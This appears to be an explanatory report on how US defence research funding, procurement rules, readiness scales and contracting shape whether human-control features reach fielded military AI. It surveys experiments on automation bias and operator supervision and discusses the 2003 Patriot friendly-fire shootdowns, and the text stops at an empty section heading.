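# How defence contracting, procurement rules and research funding affect whether human control is built into military AI

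## How does a research finding become part of a fielded military system?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes over part of the work of watching, planning, deciding or fighting. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, suggest targets and steer drones, and some weapons use it to pick out and strike a target after launch. Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise, correct and stop such machines. How much of that work reaches the systems soldiers use, and how do research budgets, buying rules, contractors' interests and testing help or hinder it? Most of the evidence comes from the United States, whose rules and budgets are the best documented, with Britain, the European Union,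 Australia and Ukraine as comparisons.

Human control is the practical ability of commanders and operators to understand, direct, correct and stop a system that acts partly on its own. The operator of an armed drone has human control if the screen shows which vehicle the drone has selected as its target and there is still time to call off the attack. A human-control requirement states this ability as a testable property of the design, for instance that the drone must break off within two seconds of an abort command. Governance architecture is the wider arrangement of technical functions, approvals, records and lines of responsibility that determines who may authorise which actions by a system. For example, it could combine a software lock that keeps the warhead unarmed until a named officer approves the strike, a log of the approval, and a standing order that makes the officer answerable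 for it.

Suppose a university laboratory finds that operators catch more of a targeting aid's mistakes when they see the camera image before the machine's recommendation. The study is invented, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a real problem. Officials might cite the study in a policy on responsible AI, but that would not oblige anyone to use a particular screen design. A programme office, the government team that writes the requirements, awards the contract and manages the purchase, might use the finding to write a requirement that a company deliver the image-first screen and prove that it works. Or the fielded system might include the screen, so that soldiers use it on duty.

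People often mistake one of these outcomes for another, and none guarantees the next. A programme office can drop a requirement to save money. A software update can remove a feature that passed every test. A company can also build the screen without any policy or requirement to do so.

### The budget categories

The US government pays for most of this work through one yearly appropriation to the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The appropriation covers research, development, test and evaluation, or RDT&E. Budget documents list it in eight categories by type of work, each with a code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The amounts below are for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and come from the department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research lines.

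| Code | Category | What the money buys | FY2025, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge with no particular product in view | 2.7 | 2% |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work towards a known military need | 6.2 | 4% |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and early demonstrations | 9.8 | 7% |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic settings | 35.7 | 25% |
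| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering of the system the military means to buy | 23.9 | 17% |
| 6.6 | Management support | Ranges, staff and studies | 12.7 | 9% |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or cleared for full production | 51.4 | 36% |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Buying, maintaining and modernising software | 0.9 | under 1% |

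The first three rows, which the department calls science and technology, receive 13% of the money and would include a study of how operators read a screen. The screen of an actual weapon is developed under 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7, which receive more than three-quarters of the money and are mostly run by different managers. The funding gap may widen, because for fiscal year 2027 the Department of War asked Congress for a fifth less basic research money than it had in 2025 and nearly three times as much for prototypes. More than half of the requested prototype money is what budget officials call mandatory funding, which depends on separate legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

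### Who decides at each step

A study begins as an item in a budget proposal. *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes how defence leaders first set priorities. Each research organisation, such as a service's laboratory, then decides which projects to propose and lists their costs. Senior officials review the proposals, and Congress appropriates the money. Almost two years can pass between proposal and funding. In the invented case, laboratory managers choose the study and 6.1 or 6.2 money pays for it.

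Turning the finding into a working screen requires 6.3 or 6.4 money. A laboratory can run the early demonstrations itself. The Pentagon's research office also pays for some prototypes meant for all the services, through three programmes that received a total of $361.4 million in fiscal 2024. The office counts a prototype as a success only when a military department takes it into a programme of record, which is a purchase with its own continuing line in the budget.

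Next, a military customer has to ask for the technology. The services write requirements for their own equipment, and a council of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, has validated those that several services share. The Pentagon's research chief has the best view of the research but does not write the requirements. The chief advises the council on what is technically feasible, and one official told GAO that the chief has no authority to make the council act on that advice.

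Deputy Secretary Feinberg's memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* set up a board to tie requirements to funding. Congress has also written a new, faster process into law. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*, this process will seek solutions from industry "rather than prescribing exquisite systems to be built". Looser requirements leave more of the design, which includes the operator's controls, to the company.

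Human control depends heavily on how requirements are worded at this stage. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe the military's task as writing "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before it invites bids. "Operators shall remain in control" meets none of these criteria, whereas "Operators in trials shall reject nine out of ten false targets" would meet all three, and a bidder could price it.

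The programme office then awards a contract that sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. It usually uses 6.5 money if the system still needs engineering. The company that signs is the prime contractor, and it answers to the government for its own work and its subcontractors'. If the image-first screen depends on a subcontractor's software, the prime contractor has to put the same duty into that subcontract, which contracting staff call flow-down.

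Programme managers now answer to a single powerful official, the "portfolio acquisition executive". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced this direct line of authority in November 2025, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives power to move money and "quickly adjust system features". In the Air Force and Space Force, they will oversee requirements, programming, buying, testing and upkeep, according to Defense Daily's *Department Of The Air Force Gets In Line With Hegseth Acquisition Reform*. An executive who cares about the image-first screen could add it within weeks, but another who finds it slow could remove it just as fast.

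Testing comes in two forms. In developmental testing, engineers check the design against its specification, so if the specification doesn't call for a human control, they won't test for one. In operational testing, troops use the system under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work as intended before they reach the field (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Its account held $349 million in fiscal 2025, and the department has requested $112 million for 2027.

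If the tests go well, senior acquisition officials approve production and the service pays for it from its procurement budget, which is separate from research money. For certain autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, also requires a review by senior officials. Oakley's GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025), reports that major programmes now expect to take almost 12 years from their start to deliver even an initial capability. By then, a requirement written at the start may rest on research into an earlier generation of machines.

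The design can also change after the system is fielded. 6.7 money pays for upgrades and 6.8 money for some software work, and suppliers retrain AI models as new data arrive. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps sending updates, usually through a cloud platform. They also point out that the phases of an AI purchase often overlap and repeat. Someone may therefore have to argue for keeping the image-first screen at every release, long after the people who asked for it have moved to other posts.

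### Technology readiness levels and the valley of death

Officials need a way to judge whether an invention is mature enough to build into a weapon, and they use a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines nine technology readiness levels:

1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
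2. They have formulated a concept or application.
3. Analysis and experiments have proved the concept's critical function.
4. Components work together in a laboratory.
5. Components work in a "relevant environment", one that simulates the most important and most stressing conditions of use.
6. A prototype works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype works in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or a vehicle.
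8. The finished system has passed its tests.
9. The system has succeeded in real missions.

Congress bars a major programme from passing Milestone B, the decision that opens full development, until the responsible official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. In practice, that means reaching level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, though the official can waive the requirement.

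The scale measures whether the technology performs, not whether a person can use it well. According to the guidebook, assessments may leave out human systems integration, the discipline that fits a design to the people who operate, maintain and command it. The suggested evidence for software at level 6 includes an analysis of the human-computer environment, but that analysis need only have "begun". The evidence does not have to cover performance under real user interaction until level 7. A targeting aid can therefore qualify for full development when the study of how operators handle it has barely started.

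Assessors assign a level only to "critical technology elements", which the system needs to meet its operational requirements and which are also new or technically risky. An abort function made of familiar parts is neither new nor risky, so it gets no level. If no requirement mentions human control, the function also fails the first condition. The programme manager proposes the list of critical elements and, with superiors' approval, picks the independent experts who assess them. The guidebook cautions that contractors' managers can be too optimistic about a technology's maturity before an award, when they are trying to secure funding.

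The Pentagon has recognised part of this problem, and in August 2025 it adopted a companion scale, the Human Readiness Levels, which track how ready a technology is for safe and effective human use. In the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), Chris DeLuca, director of specialty engineering, called the earlier lack of such a measure "a critical gap". A project should now advance on both scales together, but the announcement mentions no legal bar like the one at Milestone B for a project that advances on only one.

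Many projects stop after the laboratory demonstration. The laboratory has spent its science and technology money, and no programme office has a requirement for the result or a budget to develop it. People in the industry call this gap in money and ownership the valley of death. Defense Daily used the phrase when it covered a GAO review of the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program. The department was then spending about $12 billion a year on science and technology and still struggling to move results into military systems.

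The budget calendar accounts for some of the gap. A programme office that sees a good demonstration today and asks for money in the next cycle may wait almost two years for it, and by then the research team may have broken up. Findings about human control face an additional difficulty because many of them, such as the design rule "show the image first", are not devices. That rule needs no factory and little money, and it could skip most of the readiness scale if a programme office wrote it into a specification. But the officials who manage transition look for prototypes to hand over, which a design rule does not provide.

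### Who does the work

The organisations that turn research findings into fielded military systems make up the defence industrial base. *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Nicastro, 2023) counts commercial firms, non-profit research centres, university laboratories and government-owned industrial facilities among them. US law also groups organisations in the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada into one National Technology and Industrial Base, according to the Congressional Research Service.

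Universities do much of the early science. In fiscal 2022 they received $1.56 billion, nearly half of the US Department of Defense's basic research money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and the department supplied 46% of federal money for university research in computer and information sciences. Government laboratories also propose and run their own projects.

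Prime contractors sell the finished product. They include older companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and newer ones such as Anduril and Saronic, which grew with venture capital. The two groups differ in size and lobbying budget, but *The Invisible Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts both in the top tier of the supply chain. The US defence department has more than 200,000 suppliers but poor information about the lower tiers, as Defense Daily reported in *GAO Finds DoD Has Not Identified Lower-Tier Suppliers*. That report concerned the foreign origin of parts, but the same lack of information would make it hard to check whether a requirement for operator controls had reached the subcontractor who writes the code.

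Commercial AI companies, by contrast, develop a model for the general market, and the military customer arrives later, when many design choices have already been made. *Bridging the AI / Acquisition Divide* (Cooke, Roberts and Arendt, 2023) observes that industry often understands the government's AI requirements better than the government does. It also describes several bureaucratic layers between the people who write requirements, those who build the system, those who test it and those who use it, and recommends putting all these people on one team. Cooke, Roberts and Arendt work as consultants in this field, so they have an interest in reform, but the layers they describe match the path above, and the researcher who ran the original study has no fixed place in any of them.

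### Why the evidence is thin

Classified programmes took $35.3 billion of the $143.3 billion in research funding in fiscal 2025, about a quarter. Even the Pentagon's own research office estimates that it knows only 70% to 80% of what the services are developing in fields that include AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Research on human control is hard to find in the open part of the budget. The Army's science and technology lines have names such as "Lethality Technology" and "Next Generation Combat Vehicle Technology", and none has human control in its title. The closest applied research line may be "Manpower/Personnel/Training Technology", which received $19.1 million in fiscal 2025. Research on how operators control a robotic vehicle could fall under the vehicle line, where an outsider would not see it.

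The department also hasn't kept good track of what becomes of its research. A senior official told GAO that for a long time "transition" generally meant only integration into an acquisition programme. In August 2022 three under secretaries widened the term to include fielding a new capability directly and transferring technology to industry or another agency. A group to track transitions was formally set up in February 2024 and was still working in August 2025. All of these definitions concern technologies, so a count based on them would miss a finding that changed one line of a specification.

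Companies also guard their designs, and programme offices publish few of their requirements or test results. Policies are public, so citations in policy are the best-documented outcome of research, though they are the weakest evidence of what a soldier can do at the controls. Goussac and Boulanin interviewed procurement officials and held a closed workshop, but still concluded that how states carry out their commitments on responsible military AI within their faster buying processes "remains difficult to establish".

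## What has research found about keeping people in control of autonomous systems?

Researchers have run many experiments on the problem behind the imaginary image-first screen. In most of them, people sit at a simulated screen, get advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong, and decide whether to follow it. Others measure how well people watch a machine that works by itself, or how many drones one person can handle. Many participants are students or online volunteers, so a weapon designer has to ask whether each result would hold for a trained crew.

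### Following wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

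The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. But the AI was right in about half of the rounds, so those figures understate the risk from bad advice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and civilians about 18%.

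Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in some 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to use because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The number of rounds behind it matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Rejecting good advice is still a danger. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

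The cadets did better partly because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely above chance. But the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. The researchers think military education helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. In addition, a 12-minute survey does not reproduce the conditions of a tired crew under fire.

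Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had passed extensive testing, whereas the civilians hardly reacted to that information. This suggests that a screen should show how reliable the aid has proved in trials. The figure has to be accurate, because trained people will act on it. In the experiment, cadets responded to the label even though the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

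The civilians came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The researchers scored each person's background in AI from knowledge, experience and familiarity. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A short AI course might therefore make operators rely more on the machine, and further training might then reduce that reliance. This is a guess, because the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. The rates also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

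*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much bleaker result from a simulated drone mission, run first with 135 people from a university sample and then with 423 people online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

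When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. It made little difference whether the robot had a human-like body or was a plain machine that sent text. People who reversed their answer had been less sure of it, and people who rated the robot as intelligent were more likely to reverse theirs.

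In both studies, people committed to their own answer before they heard the machine's, which is the simplest form of independent check. This worked fairly well in the aircraft task, even for civilians, but failed in the drone task. That is probably because people judging aircraft had seen enough to work out the answer, while people in the drone task had only a fading memory to set against the robot's confident answer. The rates are not strictly comparable, because some of the reversals in the drone task happened to be right. Still, the contrast suggests that one inexpensive measure is to keep the sensor image on the screen, with its age, until the operator has decided, so that the operator has evidence for an independent judgement.

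Holbrook and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, delaying the AI's advice to give the operator time to deliberate, or showing it only when the operator asks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had tried similar measures on 199 people choosing healthier meals. The measures reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A programme office that asks test users which screen they like could therefore easily buy one that does less to prevent overreliance.

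Some decisions have no right answer that the operator can check. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a command simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

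The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect, so the result is closer to ordinary persuasion than to automation bias in the narrow sense. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, and every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, so some of the change in their answers may have other causes. Tossell and colleagues conclude that a system should present competing values together instead of pushing one option. A classroom study also cannot reproduce the scale of software's influence, because one program can give the same bad advice to every headquarters that uses it, whereas a bad human adviser misleads one commander.

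Cummings (2004) warned in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* that people who get a computer's solution tend to stop looking for information that contradicts it, and that short deadlines make this worse. Cummings advised against high levels of automation in military command and control, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. Newer experiments support the warning but suggest the bias is less of a fixed human weakness, because how often people defer to the machine depends on who they are, what they can see and what they believe about it.

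### Time pressure

These experiments provide only limited evidence that people check less when hurried, the problem a minimum review time would address. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a shorter deadline with a more obscured aircraft, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the shorter deadline.

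The drone experiment suggests that making operators wait has limits. Participants could look at the final image for as long as they wanted, and most of the time they still gave way to a robot that answered at random. Twenty extra seconds help if the operator can use them to zoom in, compare a second sensor or call someone, but otherwise the operator will just wait for the button to unlock.

AI can also increase how much people have to review. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI mission-planning tools in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, the tools helped people produce three times as many valid solutions, and the machines made errors about as often as people did, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. In the second, the tools produced about ten options in 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according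 to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

The machine was fast in that second experiment, but an officer told Breaking Defense (2025) that some of its plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reported that the tools were as accurate as people. Both can be true if people's plans were also poor, but a hurried reviewer could still easily miss subtle errors.

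In the third experiment, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to draw up plans, and 48% of the plans were viable. The best AI tool was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its plans were viable, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison somewhat favours AI because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, and that the winning company had cleaned up all the briefing data for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

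Henley stresses that people still make the final decisions but gives no figure for how often they caught a bad plan, and that figure matters more for human control. The Air Force continued testing in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported in July that decisions were again faster, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, covered another round in September.

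If 97% of a tool's plans are viable, about one in 33 is bad. The officer reviewing them will usually see many good plans before a bad one, which makes the bad one harder to spot. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. More accurate AI can therefore weaken the human check. One answer is to plant known errors among the machine's recommendations in training and exercises, count how many the operators catch, and treat that count as a property of the system. This costs almost nothing compared with a planning tool.

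### Watching instead of doing

Some systems act without a human decision each time, while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. People who only watch lose track of what is happening and take over badly, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this problem with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, did varying amounts of the work and then failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after it failed. The amount of control people had kept while the automation was running made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris attributed the poorer grasp mainly to the shift from active to passive thinking, and not simply to boredom or missing information on the screen.

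If that is right, a better display alone will not solve the problem. The operator has to keep doing some of the work, such as choosing which area to search while the software flies the aircraft. The design also has to give the operator a realistic amount of time to take over. If a weapon alerts its operator three seconds before impact, the operator has little chance to use the abort button. The best-known military example of the danger of crews defaulting to automatic settings is the Patriot missile system, whose failures contributed to three deaths in 2003.

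A laboratory navigation task differs greatly from work at an air-defence post. Trained crews have procedures and colleagues that students lack, but they also work longer shifts with less happening, so training may not cancel the effect.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Armed forces want one operator to handle many drones, because people cost more than software. Robotics researchers start from a simple estimate:

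N = NT / IT + 1

Here N is the number of vehicles, NT is the neglect time (how long a vehicle can work safely without attention) and IT is the interaction time (how long the operator needs to deal with it). If a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle six.

The estimate is too high because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator's attention and the time the operator needs to remember what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to a simulation, and the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control fell by up to 67%. The largest delays occurred when operators had not noticed that a vehicle needed them. In the example above, an extra 10 seconds per visit doubles the length of each visit to 20 seconds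 and cuts the estimate from six drones to three.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how many missiles one person could supervise. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them in flight to urgent targets. At 16, performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. From this, the researchers proposed a rule of thumb that problems are likely once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. Designers can apply that figure more widely than a limit on the number of missiles, which depends on how much each missile can do by itself.

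*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found in a later field exercise that one person could do so and was overloaded only for short periods. This is compatible with the Navy result because the tasks differed. The person supervising the swarm gave orders to groups, such as "surround this building", and did not follow each robot, while the Navy personnel made a decision about every missile. The exercise is therefore not evidence that one person can judge 100 targets. A cap on the number of systems per operator should be based on how many decisions need human judgement, not on the number of machines.

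### Do explanations help?

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 to test whether explaining a machine's reasoning would keep operators from trusting it too much or too little. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the programme's user studies, which had about 12,700 participants in all.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but whether the explanations improved people's performance depended on the task. Explanations helped when the problem was hard enough for people to need them, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. They could also worsen performance, because reading and interpreting them takes effort. Most participants were unsupervised online volunteers, so we can infer little from the results about an operator who is also listening to a radio.

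In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice with and without explanations on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. This conflicts with the DARPA finding that explanations help most when the AI errs, probably in part because the tasks differed. Explanations help only people who can recognise a bad one, and give everyone else another reason to agree with the AI.

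People may also not read an AI system's explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not study every explanation in detail, contrary to the researchers' assumption. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, favoured designs that make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

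A requirement that "the system shall explain its recommendations" achieves very little. A buyer would do better to require that operators who see the explanation reject more wrong recommendations than operators who don't, and to test this. Ratings of trust or satisfaction are the wrong measure because they can rise while decisions get worse. For a targeting aid, the most useful explanation may be to mark on the image the feature the software relied on, and to warn the operator when conditions differ from those in its trials.

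### Why "a human in the loop" is not a finding about control

Officials often reassure the public that a human will stay "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. The phrase describes the person's place in the process without specifying what they can do there.

The drone experiment had a human in the loop in every trial. A person made the final identification and decided whether to fire. In the online version, when the robot disagreed with them, participants were right 41% of the time, which is worse than chance and much worse than they would have done by ignoring the robot. The West Point cadets were also in the loop, but they rejected most of the bad advice, so the term "human in the loop" can describe both effective and ineffective human control.

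Adding a person to a good machine does not reliably improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This counts more against approval steps that are only a formality than against human control, because most of the experiments scored accuracy, while a commander who approves a strike is also legally responsible for it and may know things about the mission that sensors do not detect.

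Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz's list of conditions for giving a real role to people who supervise a system "on the loop", meaning that they watch it and can intervene. They need training, time to act, and adequate information about the target, the system and the situation. The system has to be predictable and properly tested. An engineer can build or a tester can check each of these conditions. Lushenko also notes that the popular terms "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" have no agreed measure.

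In an October 2023 experiment, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges which features of an AI system would make them trust it. A degree of human control was one, along with precision, non-lethal use and international oversight. The survey recorded attitudes, not performance. But if officers trust a system more because a human is involved, suppliers have a reason to advertise human involvement whether or not the person can change anything.

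Human control can fail because of an organisation's orders as well as an operator's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues point out that a headquarters could order its staff to accept the software's output more readily than its accuracy justifies. An alert officer who followed that order would then approve bad targets. Better screen design wouldn't fix this problem, but a log can expose it.

### From findings to requirements

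The table turns the findings into requirements that a programme office could write and a tester could check. The numbers are only examples, and a real programme would have to set its own from trials with its crews.

| Measure | Example of a requirement | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence stays visible | The sensor image and its age remain on screen until the operator decides | Indirect, from comparing the aircraft and drone tasks |
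| Independent check | The operator records an identification before the advice appears | Mixed; fails when the operator has no evidence to check |
| Display of uncertainty | The screen shows the error rate from trials in similar conditions, or a warning that no such trials exist | Cadets respond to claims about testing, true or false |
| Minimum review time | Approval stays locked for 20 seconds after the image opens | Weak; no clean test of time alone |
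| Planted errors | Operators catch nine of ten false recommendations in an exercise | Good evidence of the problem, less of the cure |
| Active role | The operator sets the search area and priorities during the mission | Good in the laboratory |
| Limit on workload | Operators in trials are busy less than 70% of the time | Tested on Navy personnel in a simulation |
| Tested abort | The weapon breaks off within two seconds of the command, in nine of ten trials with a poor radio link | Engineering logic, not a behavioural finding |
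| Limits on area and duration | The weapon disarms outside a set area or after 15 minutes | Engineering logic |
| Logs | The system records what the operator saw, when, and what the operator decided | Needed to measure most of the rest |

Some of these measures work against each other. A locked approval button gives an operator time to think, but the delay could be fatal when a ship is defending itself against an incoming missile. Planted errors keep people alert in exercises, but they would be dangerous in combat unless the system removed them before anyone could fire. Showing operators more evidence on the screen also gives them more to read.

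The right mix of measures depends on the type of system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that the same is true of remedies. Nearly all the experiments on automation bias concern software that gives advice. They reveal little about a drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target in the last mile, because no operator is there to reject its choice. Human control over that drone consists of what the commander knew before launch and the limits on where and how long it can search for targets. The drone can't receive an abort command without a link, so the designer also has to decide what it does when the link is lost.

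## Which of these findings have reached fielded systems?

Three US systems show how much the use of such findings can vary outside the laboratory. Patriot is an air defence missile system whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, eleven years after an Army psychologist had warned about how the Army was using it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving a dozen pilots. Maven is software that US forces use to sort intelligence and prepare targets. They were using it in February 2026, when a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

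### Patriot before 2003

The Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984. According to the Congressional Research Service, its radar can track more than 100 potential targets, and its control station, the only crewed part of a unit, typically holds three operators. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise a shot before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

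John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where objects are easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode was close to all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement.

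Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. That finding reached the field in 1984, when the first tactical guidance instructed crews not to use the mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic because they had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The mode's apparent success persuaded the Army to keep relying on it.

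In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence, and urged the system's developers and trainers to be cautious. By his account, he "got nowhere". The Army later reduced both its crews' experience and their training. The evidence that Hawley foresaw the problem comes mainly from Hawley himself, and a version of the paper came out only in 2005. But the research it drew on was already public, and the Army's first guidance had contained much the same advice.

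### The two shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) names eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery had not loaded a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot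 system".

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A crew could radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds could do little except decide whether to trust the screen.

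Commanders then improvised a way to get a second look before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order led to a launch. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

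The standby rule was a human check, but it depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in, and nobody had redesigned the system around it. US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft in that campaign.

### What the inquiries asked for

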